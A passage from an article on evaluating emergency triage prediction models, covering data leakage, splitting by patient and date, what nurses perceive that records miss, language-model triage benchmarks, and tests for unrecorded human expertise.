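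Researchers also lose patients at the most urgent end of the scale. *Beyond Acuity Accuracy* (2026), which tests triage tools for use by patients themselves, built 40 cases from MIMIC-IV. It kept only visits with a recorded diagnosis and left out patients who seemed to have bypassed ordinary triage, for instance because they needed resuscitation. That makes sense for a patient-facing tool, which someone in cardiac arrest would not use, but the reason does not apply to a study of nurses' triage. Requiring complete vital signs can exclude the same patients by accident, because staff who rush a patient to a room may never fill in the triage form. *EQUITRIAGE* (2026), a study of gender bias in language models, comes closer to the nurse's situation. It requires an adult patient, a triage level and a complaint, all of which exist by the end of triage.

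What happens later in a visit can also affect how much of its record the model receives. Lasko and colleagues describe sepsis studies that cut off the records of patients who developed sepsis when it began, but kept other patients' records to the end of the stay. The model can then tell the groups apart by the length of the record, or by events that happen only near discharge. A triage study would make the same error if it cut off admitted patients' records at the decision to admit but kept other patients' records until they went home.

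### The same patient in training and test data

Emergency departments see some people repeatedly. Patients in the Maltese study averaged about 2.5 visits each. Suppose a woman with sickle cell disease comes in every few weeks in severe pain, and the nurses always give her level 2. If a researcher assigns visits to the training and test sets at random, some of hers will land in each. The model can then learn her combination of age, region, arrival time and complaint, and label her test visits correctly without having learned anything about pain.

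According to Lasko and colleagues, the developers of CheXNet, a well-known model for reading chest X-rays, at first split their data by image, so pictures of one patient could fall in both the training and test sets. The developers later corrected this. The glossary of *TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024), the current reporting guideline for clinical prediction models, now states that the two sets must not share any participants.

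Random splitting also ignores the order of visits. A model may train on a patient's 2019 visit and be tested on the same patient's 2017 visit. If the 2019 record mentions a heart attack in 2018, the model has trained on information from after the visit it is tested on. *bioLeak* (2026), a software package for finding leakage, treats this as a separate fault from sharing patients between the training and test sets, because random splitting lets later records inform predictions about earlier ones even when no patient appears in both. For example, if a department began giving level 2 to more patients with fever in 2020, a model trained on visits from before and after the change would have learned the new practice before being tested on visits from 2019.

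### Free text written after triage

Triage notes are often only a few words long, so researchers who want to test a language model may use the longer notes that physicians write. Williams, Zack and colleagues (2024) did this in *Use of a Large Language Model to Assess Clinical Acuity of Adults* with GPT-4, a 2023 OpenAI model that newer ones have since surpassed. They used 251,401 adult visits to the emergency department of the University of California, San Francisco, between 2012 and January 2023. For each visit, software extracted the complaint, the history of the illness and the list of symptoms from the earliest note by an emergency clinician. The researchers drew 10,000 pairs of patients with different triage levels, gave GPT-4 the extracted text for both patients and asked which one was more urgent. They counted an answer as correct if it matched the levels assigned at triage.

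GPT-4 was right in 89% of pairs. The sample had equal numbers of each of the ten possible pairings of triage levels, including easy ones such as level 1 against level 5. Weighted to the department's mix of levels, accuracy was 83%. It was 75% for level 2 against level 3, and 68% for level 4 against level 5.

The nurse chooses the level at triage, but the physician writes the note later, sometimes much later. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that the note may hold more information than anyone had at triage. By the time a physician writes the 57-year-old's note, the history includes the answers to the physician's questions and perhaps a remark that the patient felt better on oxygen. Physicians can often see the triage level before they meet the patient, so the level may also influence what they ask and how much they write.

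In response to the problem, the researchers checked that patients with more urgent levels were more likely to be admitted to hospital and to die within 30 days of admission. That supports the level as a measure of how ill patients were, but it doesn't show what the notes contained. The researchers also deliberately left out the vital signs, so the model had less information than the nurse in one respect, though more in another. The 89% figure doesn't show which difference mattered more.

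A resident physician read 500 of the same pairs and was right in 86%, against 88% for GPT-4. The comparison between them was fair because both used the same notes, but those notes were written after triage, so neither was in the triage nurse's position. The university's announcement, *Emergency Department Packed to the Gills?* (Berthold, 2024), describes the AI as "as good as a physician" at deciding who needs to go first, but doesn't mention when the notes were written. The study also excluded visits without a clinician's note, probably including most visits by patients who left before a clinician saw them.

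*Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route* (2026) measures how hindsight affects language models' reasoning by comparing clinical decisions made with the complete record to decisions made as the record arrives step by step. With complete records, 1,622 of the 5,700 fault labels (28%) marked claims that the evidence available at that point did not support, compared with 627 of 4,321 (15%) with stepwise records.

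Deleting giveaway words does not remove all leakage. *Building Safe and Deployable Clinical Natural Language Processing under Temporal Leakage Constraints* (2026), a paper on predicting discharge, warns that filters on time stamps and explicit terms leave indirect cues. In a triage study, a researcher might delete "admitted" from every note but leave a sentence saying that the patient's wife has gone home to fetch his pyjamas, which suggests that he was admitted.

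### Why "no time machine" is too simple a rule

The usual advice to developers is the "no time machine" rule, which bars a model from using any information from after the moment of prediction. The storage-time rule for allowed inputs is a strict version of it. Davis and colleagues (2023), in *A framework for understanding label leakage in machine learning for health care*, argue that avoiding leakage requires more nuance. They describe both appropriate and inappropriate leakage in real clinical models, and weigh leakage against a model's usefulness. In their framework, whether an input is a problem depends on the cadence, perspective and applicability of the predictions.

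These three considerations might apply to a triage model as follows. *Cadence* is how often the model predicts. A model that runs once, when the nurse saves the form, has a single cutoff. An alarm that runs every 15 minutes has a new cutoff each time, so a blood result that it can't use at 10:05 is a legitimate input at 15:00. *Perspective* is the standpoint of the prediction. The bed request at 10:02 is a fair input for predicting the next hour's bed needs, because that planning happens after the nurse's judgement, but not for a model that is meant to triage the patient independently. *Applicability* is whether the prediction can still change anything for that patient. If the patient is already in a resuscitation room, a correct warning that they are very ill is useless, and counting it as a success overstates the model's usefulness.

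The time rule is therefore too lax in some cases. Lasko and colleagues give the example of fever and a fast heart rate shortly before staff formally label a patient as having sepsis. The rule permits these signs because they come before the label, but by then the condition may be clinically obvious, so a prediction adds little. Yang and colleagues distinguish this problem from leakage. They consider an order placed by a worried clinician valid information as soon as it is visible, but say that a model that depends on it cannot be assumed to work before the clinician starts to worry.

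A rule that counts every prediction made before the outcome can include some made after staff have started planning treatment. Researchers tested the effect of this on sepsis-warning software made by Epic, a large American supplier of hospital record systems. An early version had an AUC of 0.62 when they counted every prediction made before the patient met the criteria for sepsis. When they also excluded predictions made after the first sign that staff were planning treatment, the AUC was 0.47, slightly worse than guessing. An updated version lost much less in a similar test, going from 0.82–0.92 to 0.80–0.90. Yang and colleagues caution that excluding predictions this way also changes which patients and moments are left, so the size of a drop does not measure how much the model relied on clinicians' judgement.

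### Filtering one patient's record by storage time

Ramadan and colleagues advise researchers to fix the moment of prediction in advance and then select data by the time the system stored it, not by any other time in the record. The invented timeline below does this for the 57-year-old, with the moment of prediction at 10:05, when the nurse saves the triage form. The last two columns show which entries remain after filtering by event time and by storage time.

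| Entry | Event time | Storage time | Filter on event time | Filter on storage time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age and sex | 09:50 | 09:50 | Kept | Kept |
| Diagnosis code from a hospital stay two years ago | Two years ago | A week after that stay | Kept | Kept |
| Complaint, "cough" | 09:51 | 09:51 | Kept | Kept |
| Complaint, changed to "pneumonia" | 09:51 | 11:45 | Kept | Removed |
| Request for a monitored bed | 10:02 | 10:02 | Kept | Kept |
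| Breathing rate 26, oxygen saturation 90% | 10:03 | 10:05 | Kept | Kept |
| Nurse's level, 2 | 10:05 | 10:05 | Kept | Kept |
| Breathing rate 20, on oxygen, charted for the full hour | 10:00 | 10:40 | Kept | Removed |
| List of medicines taken at home | Before arrival | 14:10 | Kept | Removed |
| Order for a chest radiograph | 10:12 | 10:12 | Removed | Removed |
| Blood results | 10:20 | 15:00 | Removed | Removed |
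| Physician's note | 10:50 | 12:30 | Removed | Removed |
| Diagnosis code for pneumonia, dated to the visit | 09:50 | Four days later | Kept | Removed |

The event-time filter keeps ten of the thirteen entries, but four of those ten were not in the system when the nurse decided. The second breathing rate may be the most harmful of the four, because it looks like an ordinary triage measurement. A nurse took it after the patient had been on oxygen for half an hour and recorded its time as ten o'clock. Albu and colleagues suggest looking for such entries by counting how many timestamps in a column fall exactly on the hour, since a large share means that staff are charting to a schedule.

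The storage-time filter keeps six entries, two of which must still be removed. The nurse's triage level is the label, and the bed request results from the judgement that the model has to reproduce. The filter removes the list of medicines, although the nurse probably asked about them.

When a dataset does not record when each entry was stored, the filter needs a substitute time. Albu and colleagues recommend assuming the latest plausible one, so an undated diagnosis code counts as known only at the end of the admission, and a drug order with a date but no hour counts as known only at the end of that day. This is safe, but in triage it removes nearly everything without an exact time, including the entire MIMIC-IV-ED triage table, which is undated.

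Errors in the researchers' code, such as a time zone mistake or a wrongly joined table, can let later data back in. To test for this, Albu and colleagues propose running the code once on the complete record and once on the record as it stood at the moment of prediction, then checking that the model's inputs are identical. For the 57-year-old, the code should give "cough" and a breathing rate of 26 whether it runs on the finished visit or only on the data up to 10:05. Albu and colleagues also recommend checking a random sample of visits by hand. Neither check will catch a wrong storage time, and the comparison is only as reliable as the hospital's history of changes. A stricter test is to run the model silently on live data, before any later records exist.

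### Tracing where each variable comes from

The bed request shows why a filter needs a review of where each variable comes from. Ramadan and colleagues recommend that clinicians and the people who run the hospital's data systems review the candidate inputs together, asking who enters each one, when, and why. Yang and colleagues would also ask whether the entry was routine or prompted by suspicion. An electrocardiogram order shows only that the patient has chest pain if every such patient gets one on arrival, but it also reflects the nurse's opinion if the nurse ordered it because the patient looked grey.

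Reviews miss leaked variables, especially in large datasets where nobody can examine every column. *REFORMS* notes that the risk of including an illegitimate variable rises with the number of variables. Leaked variables can also be hidden inside composite inputs. *Variable-aware representation, not relation typing, explains the performance of an event-graph model* (2026), which predicts deaths in intensive care, excluded diagnosis codes to prevent leakage, because they carry no time stamp. A second audit then found that the part of the researchers' earlier model that held age and sex also held the total length of the intensive care stay, which nobody knows before discharge. The researchers rebuilt the model and withdrew their earlier results in favour of the new ones.

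Ramadan and colleagues also want each article to carry a short *variable availability statement*, which names the source of each class of variable, the assumption about its timing, and how that assumption fits the intended use. For a triage model based on MIMIC-IV-ED, it might read:

> The model runs once, when the nurse saves the triage form. Age and sex come from the patient table, and we assume staff knew them at registration. Vital signs, pain score and complaint come from the triage table, which has no time stamps, so we assume staff had saved them by the end of triage and did not edit them later. The label is the triage level the nurse assigned. We use no other data.

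A statement like this does not prevent leakage by itself, and its assumptions may be false. It does let a reader quickly spot the doubtful assumption, which here is that nobody edited the complaint. Writing it also requires thinking about each class of variable, although the 37 studies that used diagnosis codes did so despite a plain warning in the documentation.

### Splitting by patient and by date

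Ramadan and colleagues ordered admissions by date, used 70% for training, 10% for tuning and 20% for the final test, then removed from the tuning and test sets every patient who also appeared in training. A triage study can do the same with visits. The split has to come before any other processing. If a researcher fills in missing temperatures with an average over all visits, for example, the test visits influence the training data. According to *bioLeak*, some tasks also need a gap between the training and test periods, so that events close to the boundary don't fall into both.

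Splitting MIMIC data by date is difficult because each patient's dates are randomly shifted, so an admission with a later date in the file may not have happened later. MIMIC-IV gives a three-year range for each patient's true dates, which allows a rough ordering. Unless Ramadan and colleagues used those ranges, their test set did not really follow their training set in time.

Removing patients who also appear in the training data takes frequent visitors out of the test, although a live model would assess them every week and could legitimately use their history. A researcher can report one score for patients absent from the training data and another for all later visits, provided the training data end before the test period begins.

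The larger limitation of keeping training and test patients separate is that it does not fix a leaky variable. The diagnosis codes reached an AUC of 0.97 even though no patient was in both sets, because the codes for both groups were recorded after discharge.

### Removing suspect variables and putting leaks back

When the origin of a variable remains in doubt, researchers can retrain the model without it. Albu and colleagues suggest building a trial model first and looking at which inputs matter most. In their example, "history of bloodstream infection" is the strongest predictor of a bloodstream infection, which may mean that the recorded history includes the current infection. In triage, an arrival mode that outranks every vital sign would be similarly suspect. *Interpretability-Guided Auditing for Clinical Language Models for Discharge Prediction* (2026) proposes examining a text model's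 most influential inputs both before and after the final training.

If performance drops sharply when a variable is removed, the model relied on that variable, but the variable may have been informative without leaking the label. A small drop does not rule out leakage, because a related variable may supply the same information. If a researcher removes the room number but keeps the time until the first physician contact, the model can still infer the nurse's triage level from the wait. Yang and colleagues argue more generally that neither a ranking of inputs nor a single removal can establish how much of a model's performance comes from clinicians' judgement. It is better to remove whole groups of variables together, such as all those recording events that follow from the triage level.

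Researchers can also let later records leak in on purpose to see how the score changes. Cifci, Öney and colleagues (2025) did this in *Interpretable Adaptive Graph Fusion Network for Mortality and Complication Prediction in ICUs*, using a database of more than 200,000 intensive care admissions to 208 American hospitals. Their model predicted six outcomes, including death and kidney injury, with an average AUC of 0.91 when they removed everything recorded from the onset of the outcome onwards. When they kept the later data, the AUC rose above 0.98. They took the difference as confirmation that removing those data was necessary.

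The contrast shows only that a known leak has an effect and that the cut removes it. Other leaks can remain. Cifci and colleagues cut each record at the outcome rather than at a fixed decision moment, so the model could use measurements from shortly before a patient deteriorated, when staff may already have been treating the problem. One of its most important inputs was the use of drugs that raise blood pressure, which intensive care staff give to patients in shock. Patients who never had the outcome have no onset at which to cut, so their records may also cover a longer period.

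In triage, the gap in score between a deliberately leaky model and a clean one depends on the label. Blood results barely improved the Maltese models' prediction of the nurse's priority, because the nurse had decided without them. A model deliberately given blood results would therefore score about the same as a clean one, and a researcher might wrongly conclude that the clean model had no leaks. The test is more informative with variables that follow from the triage level, such as the room, the order set and the waiting time. If adding these raises the score sharply, as it should, the clean model was at least not getting the same information from somewhere else. If adding them changes nothing, something in the supposedly clean data probably already reveals the level.

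### What the reporting rules ask about timing

TRIPOD+AI, which Collins and colleagues published in April 2024 to replace a 2015 version, is a 27-item checklist for reporting studies of prediction models. It asks researchers to define every predictor, including how and when they measured it. This is weaker than the storage-time rule, because a study could satisfy the item by truthfully reporting that staff took blood 30 minutes after arrival, even if the results that the model used reached the department four hours later.

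PROBAST+AI is a tool for reviewing published prediction models. According to *Traditional statistics and artificial intelligence-based prognostic models for predicting type 2 diabetes*, a review that applied it, the tool has 34 questions, 16 on model development and 18 on evaluation. They fall into four areas: participants, predictors, outcome and analysis. According to *Explainable and Interpretable AI for Voice and Speech Analysis in Clinical Care*, the part on predictors covers whether each one is available when the model is meant to run. The part on analysis covers data leakage. The check on availability is closer to what a triage study needs, because it ties the inputs to a moment of use. However, reviewers can work only from what the article reports. If it gives the time of measurement but not the time of storage, the right answer to the availability question is "no information", which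 is one of the tool's options.

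## What the nurse perceives that the record lacks

Besides gaining information through leakage that the nurse didn't have at triage, a model can lack information the nurse did have, because the nurse meets the patient and the model gets only a few typed fields. Suppose the nurse sees that the coughing 57-year-old is grey and sweating, hears the patient stop for breath mid-sentence, and learns from a daughter that the patient was confused during the night. New confusion is grounds for level 2 at decision point B, but the triage form has only "cough" and the vital signs. In this case the breathing rate and oxygen saturation lead to level 2 anyway. If they were slightly better, nothing in the model's input would support a level more urgent than 3.

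### What nurses notice

Gorick, McGee and Smith (2025), in *Assessments Under Pressure*, interviewed 11 triage nurses from across the United Kingdom and asked how they would handle three invented patients on a busy shift. The less experienced nurses described working through steps and entering vital signs into a scoring system. The more experienced ones also relied on skin colour, behaviour and gut feeling, especially when a patient looked unwell despite stable vital signs. Because they knew appearances can mislead, they treated a hunch as a reason to measure again. Nurses also compared what patients said with how they behaved, doubting high pain scores from people who seemed comfortable and watching for patients with asthma or chest pain who played down their symptoms. One pointed out that low blood pressure may be normal for someone very fit or on dialysis. The interviews show what nurses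 believe they use, not whether it makes them more accurate.

Studies of first impressions suggest that some of what a nurse perceives at triage helps predict patients' outcomes. In *The Value of the First Clinical Impression as Assessed by 18 Observations* (2023), a final-year medical student noted 18 things about each patient at a triage desk. Models built from these notes predicted who needed timely care and who would be admitted, but not who would die in hospital. Most of the patients were not critically ill, so there were probably few deaths to predict. Useful observations included the patient's breathing pattern, whether they could walk or lay on a stretcher, and whether they had brought a suitcase. *Short-term mortality in older medical emergency patients can be predicted* (2019) found that nurses' and physicians' level of concern soon after a patient arrived predicted death within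 30 days with an AUC of 0.75.

Staff can record their impression of how ill a patient looks as a number. *Emergency department patients with weakness or fatigue* (2020) cites a study in which ratings by phlebotomists, the staff who draw blood, predicted death better than the Danish triage system. In *Modification of the Emergency Severity Index Improves Mortality Prediction in Older Patients* (2019), adding a physician's "looking ill" score improved predictions of death for patients with vague complaints. The paper proposes that a score of 9 or 10 should prompt the nurse to consider level 2. A hospital could add such a field to the triage form, but the model would then have a clinician's opinion as an input.

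A camera might capture some of the same signs without anyone having to report them. *Quantification of facial cues for acute illness* (2025), a review of published studies, links acute illness to paler lips, less redness and a tired look. However, about a third of the studies made healthy volunteers briefly ill with a bacterial toxin, and the methods varied too much to combine the results.

### What should not affect the level

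Some of what the nurse perceives has no bearing on how urgently the patient needs care, although it may still influence the level.

| What the nurse perceives | Should it affect the level? | What usually reaches the data |
|---|---|---|
| Skin colour, sweating, how ill the patient looks | Yes | Nothing, or a word in a note |
| Effort of breathing | Yes | The breathing rate |
| Broken sentences, slurred or confused speech | Yes | Sometimes part of the complaint |
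| A relative's account | Yes | Whatever the nurse types |
| A suitcase | No, it shows that the patient expects to stay | Nothing |
| Crowding in the department | No, under the ESI | Nothing in MIMIC-IV-ED |
| Race, accent, dress | No | Race only |

Crowding is the most disputed row. The nurses Gorick and colleagues interviewed considered how full the department was and the risk that a patient would get worse during a long wait. There is a case for this, since chest pain is more dangerous after six hours in an unwatched waiting room than after twenty minutes. But the same patient would then get different levels on different days, and the Emergency Nurses Association wants the level to describe the patient.

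It is unclear how much crowding changes the triage level in practice. In Italy, *Five Level Triage vs. Four Level Triage in a Quaternary Emergency Department* (2023) linked a shortage of beds for patients leaving the department to much less over-triage and slightly less under-triage among less urgent patients. In Korea, *Triage accuracy and causes of mistriage* (2019) found no association between hourly arrivals and accuracy. Arrivals and bed shortages are different kinds of pressure, so both results may be right.

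The patient's race seems to affect triage, though it should not. *LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence* (Srirag, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2023 study that found disparities in nurses' triage of Black and Hispanic patients, and a 2025 study in which language models over-triaged marginalised groups even when the clinical details were the same.

When a model and a nurse disagree, either may be right. If the nurse chose level 2 because a relative described the patient's confusion, the model was wrong because it lacked that information. If the nurse chose level 4 because the waiting room was full, the model's level 3 may have been right. A study that treats the nurse's level as correct counts both disagreements as errors by the model.

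### The nurse writes the record

The nurse also shapes what reaches the record by deciding which questions to ask, what to measure and which words to type, and a worried nurse makes these choices differently. For example, if a patient says that one arm feels heavy, a nurse who suspects a stroke might type "left arm weakness", while one who suspects a strain might type "arm pain". A model that uses the recorded complaint is therefore partly using the nurse's opinion, and it cannot run until the nurse has collected and entered the information.

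Checking storage times does not help, because all these entries exist by the decision moment. Removing orders does not help either, because suspicion can also prompt someone to take a measurement, as Yang and colleagues point out. *Machine learning for patient risk stratification* (Beaulieu-Jones, Yuan and colleagues, 2021), a study of 42.9 million admissions that they cite, shows how well a model can predict from clinicians' choices alone. Its models predicted death in hospital with an AUC of 0.89 once they had the first day's charges. A triage form contains far fewer such choices than a day of hospital care, so the effect at triage is presumably smaller.

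Missing vital signs are the clearest example at triage. In *Abnormal vital signs are strong predictors for intensive care unit admission* (2012), 12.5% of patients had no breathing rate recorded at first triage. A machine records heart rate and blood pressure, but someone has to decide to count breaths. The nurse may skip the count because a patient with a sprained wrist is chatting comfortably, or because staff are rushing another patient to a resuscitation room. *Risk factors associated with short term mortality changes over time* (2018), a Danish study, adds that a value may be missing because it was too low to measure.

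A gap in the record can therefore be a strong predictor. In *Critically deviating vital signs among patients with non-specific diagnoses* (2023), a study of ambulance records, the odds of dying within 48 hours were about 86 times as high for patients with incomplete vital signs as for patients with normal ones. The confidence interval runs from 12 to 624, so the direction of the association is clear but its size is very uncertain.

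*Accuracy of emergency department triage using the Emergency Severity Index* (2018), a study in Brazil, found that nurses were more likely to give a high-acuity patient a middle level when they had not measured oxygen saturation (odds ratio 2.81) or when the measured saturation was low (2.18). Perhaps nurses who were not worried did not measure it, and so missed the warning. If so, a model trained on the nurses' levels would learn that missing saturation means a less urgent patient, and would repeat the mistake. A model trained on deaths might learn from the same missing value that the patient is in danger.

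Researchers handle these gaps in different ways. Pokharel and colleagues kept only visits with every triage field filled in, which prevents a model from learning from the gaps but loses some of the sickest patients. KATE went the other way and used missing-value features. Qiang and colleagues give their model a list of which fields are present and also compute a reliability score for each visit:

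reliability = (sum of the weights of the recorded fields) / (sum of the weights of all fields)

The model learns the weights during training, and it can rely less on the structured data when the reliability score for that data is low. The full model under-triaged 9.6% of the MIMIC visits, and removing the reliability scores for the structured data and the text raised this rate by 1.5 percentage points. The researchers also hid half of the recorded values at random and saw the score fall, as intended. But nurses do not skip measurements at random, so this test does not show how the model would perform in a department that began taking every measurement for every patient.

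### From a finished record to a conversation

Srirag and colleagues tested how much depends on the finished record by giving six language models the same 425 MIMIC-IV-ED visits in two forms, as completed records and as simulated conversations between a nurse and a patient. They measured agreement with the recorded level by quadratic weighted kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance, and penalises large misses more than small ones. The models scored between 0.59 and 0.70 with the records. Every model did worse with the conversations, and more conversation barely helped. Removing the opening exchange about the complaint changed the scores, but removing later exchanges made almost no difference.

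The models could then decide when they had enough information to choose. On 50 of the conversations, the best model scored 0.295, while three emergency clinicians scored between 0.887 and 0.943 and usually waited longer before choosing. The models included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5, which newer models have since replaced.

The information was evidently in the conversations, since the clinicians found it. The models did better when somebody had already selected what mattered, which is the nurse's job at triage. However, the clinicians' scores are probably higher than they would be with real patients, because software wrote the conversations from cases with a known level. *TriageSim* (2026), which describes one of the two programs used, predicts that level 1 conversations will be shorter than those at other levels, so length alone may have been a clue. Simulation is hard to avoid, because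 privacy rules make recordings of real triage conversations scarce.

### ELICITED: rebuilding the interview

In *ELICITED*, Zhu, Shi and Zhou (2026) test whether a language model can do the nurse's questioning. They turned 4,041 MIMIC-IV-ED visits by 3,888 patients into dialogues between two language models, one playing the nurse and the other the patient, each with access to different parts of the record.

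| Who has it | Information |
|---|---|
| The nurse model, from the start | Age, sex, first vital signs, diagnoses from earlier visits |
| The patient model, which can reveal it when asked | Complaint, pain score, how the patient arrived, medicines taken at home, earlier diagnoses |
| Neither | The recorded level, later vital signs, drugs given in the department, discharge diagnoses, how the visit ended |

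In each round the nurse model speaks and the patient model answers. The patient model has a persona that sets how talkative it is and how well it remembers, without changing the clinical facts. A verifier matches each stated fact to an entry in the record and notes the round in which it first came up. Half of the dialogues had eight rounds or fewer. The patient stated the complaint first in 98.8% of cases, but only about 40% of the facts about home medicines came up.

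To check that the answers were relevant to triage, the researchers trained a logistic regression on other patients to predict the recorded level from the facts known so far. By round ten, the dialogues had revealed 66% of the patient's facts and 86% of those the researchers considered important for triage. The regression then predicted the recorded level correctly for 59% of visits, compared with 42% for always predicting level 3, the most common level.

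The 17-point gain is not all due to the conversation, because the regression also had the age and vital signs that the nurse model saw from the start. Its reported uncertainty, measured as entropy, fell from 1.61 to about 1.04. Five equally likely levels would give an entropy of 1.61, so the starting point seems to be a model with no information. A fairer baseline would be the regression's accuracy with the vital signs but no answers from the patient.

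The main experiments used 1,013 visits and 11 language models. In the first experiment, each model interviewed the same simulated patient for up to ten rounds. In the second, every model read the same finished dialogue and predicted the triage level. The AUC below is the average of five AUCs, one for each level against all the others.

| Model | Patient facts obtained by round ten | AUC | Weighted kappa | Under-triage |
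|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 63.9% | 0.763 | 0.517 | 41.3% |
| GPT-5.6 | 66.1% | 0.711 | 0.400 | 37.3% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 58.1% | 0.671 | 0.411 | 46.0% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 59.6% | 0.668 | 0.367 | 44.0% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 58.1% | 0.668 | 0.404 | 45.3% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 64.1% | 0.630 | 0.298 | 33.7% |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 67.7% | 0.621 | 0.124 | 40.5% |
| gpt-oss-20B | 66.9% | 0.611 | 0.321 | 53.1% |
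| Qwen3-14B | 60.0% | 0.574 | 0.123 | 47.1% |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 68.0% | 0.559 | 0.052 | 62.1% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 60.3% | 0.517 | 0.159 | 53.0% |

Skill at asking questions did not go with skill at judging urgency. GLM-4.7-Flash obtained the most facts, but the levels it assigned agreed with the recorded ones hardly more than chance would. The models differed little until after the first six rounds, in which they all asked the obvious questions. Claude Fable 5 judged best, yet it still under-triaged 41% of visits. Qiang and colleagues' model had a far lower rate, but it was trained on this hospital's levels, and the ELICITED sample deliberately includes many urgent patients, who leave more room for under-triage.

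Zhu and colleagues also looked at cases where a model gave level 4 or 5 to a patient recorded as level 1 or 2. Most models with enough such cases to compare were about as confident in these errors as in their correct answers, or more so. GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5 were less confident in these errors, so a hospital could use these two models' confidence to flag doubtful cases. The models also wrote a closing message to the patient. GPT-5.6 did best on this task, with 66% of its clinical statements supported by the dialogue.

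Every fact that the patient model in ELICITED can reveal comes from the record, so the benchmark does not recover unrecorded information. The complaint is a phrase typed by staff, which the patient model turns back into speech. Between 12% and 22% of the models' questions were about details of the symptoms, which a real nurse would also ask about, but MIMIC-IV-ED has little beyond the complaint and the pain score to answer them. The simulated patient cannot look grey, struggle for breath or bring a daughter who describes a bad night. The benchmark therefore tests how well a model extracts recorded facts through conversation, and a model that did well could still miss what an experienced nurse would notice.

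### Testing whether people know something the data lack

Unrecorded information may still affect people's decisions in ways that can be detected. *Auditing for Human Expertise* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2023) presents a statistical test for this. Comparing accuracy is not enough, because a person can use information the model lacks and still be less accurate. A nurse who interprets vital signs crudely but notices confusion might be less accurate than a model overall, but would still be right about some patients for whom the model lacks the necessary information.

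Write *X* for the recorded features, *Y* for the outcome and *Ŷ* for the person's decision. If the person adds nothing to the recorded features, then among patients with the same *X* the decision has no relation to the outcome:

*Y* ⊥ *Ŷ* | *X*

Researchers test whether physicians can tell apart patients whose recorded features are identical or nearly so. They pair such patients, then swap the physicians' two decisions within each pair with probability one half. They count how many decisions now disagree with the outcome, and repeat the process many times. Suppose two patients have the same features, and the physician admitted the one who later needed an urgent procedure and sent home the one who recovered. Swapping makes both decisions wrong. If physicians could not tell such patients apart, swaps would reduce errors about as often as they increased them. The *p*-value is roughly the share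 of swapped datasets in which the decisions fit the outcomes at least as well as in the real one.

Alur and colleagues applied the test to 3,617 patients with acute gastrointestinal bleeding who came to three hospitals' emergency departments between 2014 and 2018. The physician's decision was whether to admit the patient. The outcome was a procedure to stop the bleeding, death within 30 days, or readmission within 30 days after being sent home. About 42% of patients had one of these. The recorded features were the nine inputs to the Glasgow-Blatchford score, a standard risk score that includes blood pressure, pulse and two blood results.

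The score did better than physicians by ordinary measures. Physicians admitted 86% of patients, with a sensitivity of 99%, a specificity of 24% and an accuracy of 55%. Admitting everyone with a score above 1 gave a sensitivity of 98%, a specificity of 33% and an accuracy of 60%.

The swap test nevertheless showed that physicians knew something the nine inputs did not contain. Among 1,000 pairs of patients with identical inputs, swapping the two patients' decisions would have increased errors in 42 pairs and reduced them in 2 (*p* < 0.001). Swapping changed nothing in the other 956 pairs because the two patients had the same decision or the same outcome.

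With only 100 pairs, swapping would have increased errors in five and reduced them in one. These six pairs can be swapped or left alone in 64 ways. One way has fewer errors than the real decisions, and six have the same number. Counting ties as half gives 4 in 64, or about 6%. The study's random swaps gave 0.061, which is not strong evidence on its own.

The physicians had information outside the score's nine variables, but much of it could have been elsewhere in the record. Whether a patient takes blood thinners, for example, is often on file. The test detects useful extra information but does not measure how useful it is, and here the evidence came from 44 of 1,000 pairs. The physicians were also deciding later than triage, since they had blood results.

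A more serious objection is that the decision to admit can affect the outcome, which the researchers say their method does not consider. If two patients bleed equally and only one is admitted, that patient may have a procedure that cannot be done at home, while the other recovers without it. The physician will then appear to have seen a difference between them. The researchers reply that a specialist, not the emergency physician, usually decides on the procedure, and that they could see who was readmitted. This reduces the problem, but some patients who would have had a procedure in hospital will still have recovered unnoticed at home.

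Researchers could run the same test on triage without modelling how nurses think. They would pair patients with the same age, vital signs and complaint, swap the nurses' triage levels within each pair, and check whether the levels then fit a later outcome less well. If the levels reflected only crowding or habit beyond the recorded features, swapping would not worsen the fit on average, so the test could distinguish useful unrecorded information from noise. However, the level affects how soon a patient gets treatment, which may change the outcome. Close pairs also become scarce as the number of features grows, and Alur and colleagues say that their method does not scale well to many features. A simpler alternative is to train one model with the human judgement and one without, and compare them on new patients, as researchers at Mount Sinai in New York did with nurses' predictions of admission.

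Either check would understate what nurses know. If the nurse has written "looks unwell" in the complaint or skipped a measurement out of alarm, the recorded features reflect part of the nurse's judgement. Matching patients on those features removes that part from the comparison, which then captures only what the nurse knew but did not convey through the form.

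## Which answer counts as correct

Suppose a nurse gives the coughing 57-year-old level 2 because the patient's daughter said the patient had been confused overnight, while a model that has only the triage form assigns level 3. Researchers decide which level is correct by accepting the one the nurse recorded, asking experts to read the triage record and assign their own level, or working out a level from what happened later in the visit.

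### The level the nurse recorded

The recorded level is a useful standard because it exists for almost every visit, covers the whole scale, and was chosen by a nurse who had met the patient. It is also the right standard for a hospital that wants a model to reproduce its usual practice. Aljohani, Ho and colleagues (2026) score models on children's visits this way in *Domain-Adapted Small Language Models for Reliable Clinical Triage*. They explain that the nurse's level is not a perfect gold standard and that they are testing how well models reproduce routine decisions, not clinical correctness.

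The usual test of nurses' accuracy is a set of written practice cases with official answers. Eighty-seven trained nurses in Brazil, the United Arab Emirates and the United States matched the official answers 59.2% of the time, and accuracy did not differ by country or experience. They did better on medium-acuity cases (76.4%) than on high-acuity ones (44.1%). In *Nurses' accuracy and self-perceived ability using the Emergency Severity Index triage tool* (Jordi, Grossmann and colleagues, 2015), 69 nurses at four Swiss hospitals triaged 30 such cases. They were right on 59.6% of cases, under-triaged 26.8% and over-triaged 13.6%, and 78% of the nurses felt confident using the scale.

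Accuracy may be higher with real patients, because nurses can see and hear them, and because the Swiss test included nearly as many level 1 cases as level 3 cases. Level 3 is the most common level in practice and the one on which the Swiss nurses were most accurate (73%, against 43% for level 1 and 48% for level 2). If they were equally accurate at each level on the mix of levels in the Californian data of Sax and colleagues, their overall accuracy would be about 68%. This estimate is rough because nurses assigned the levels in the Californian data, and some of those levels are wrong.

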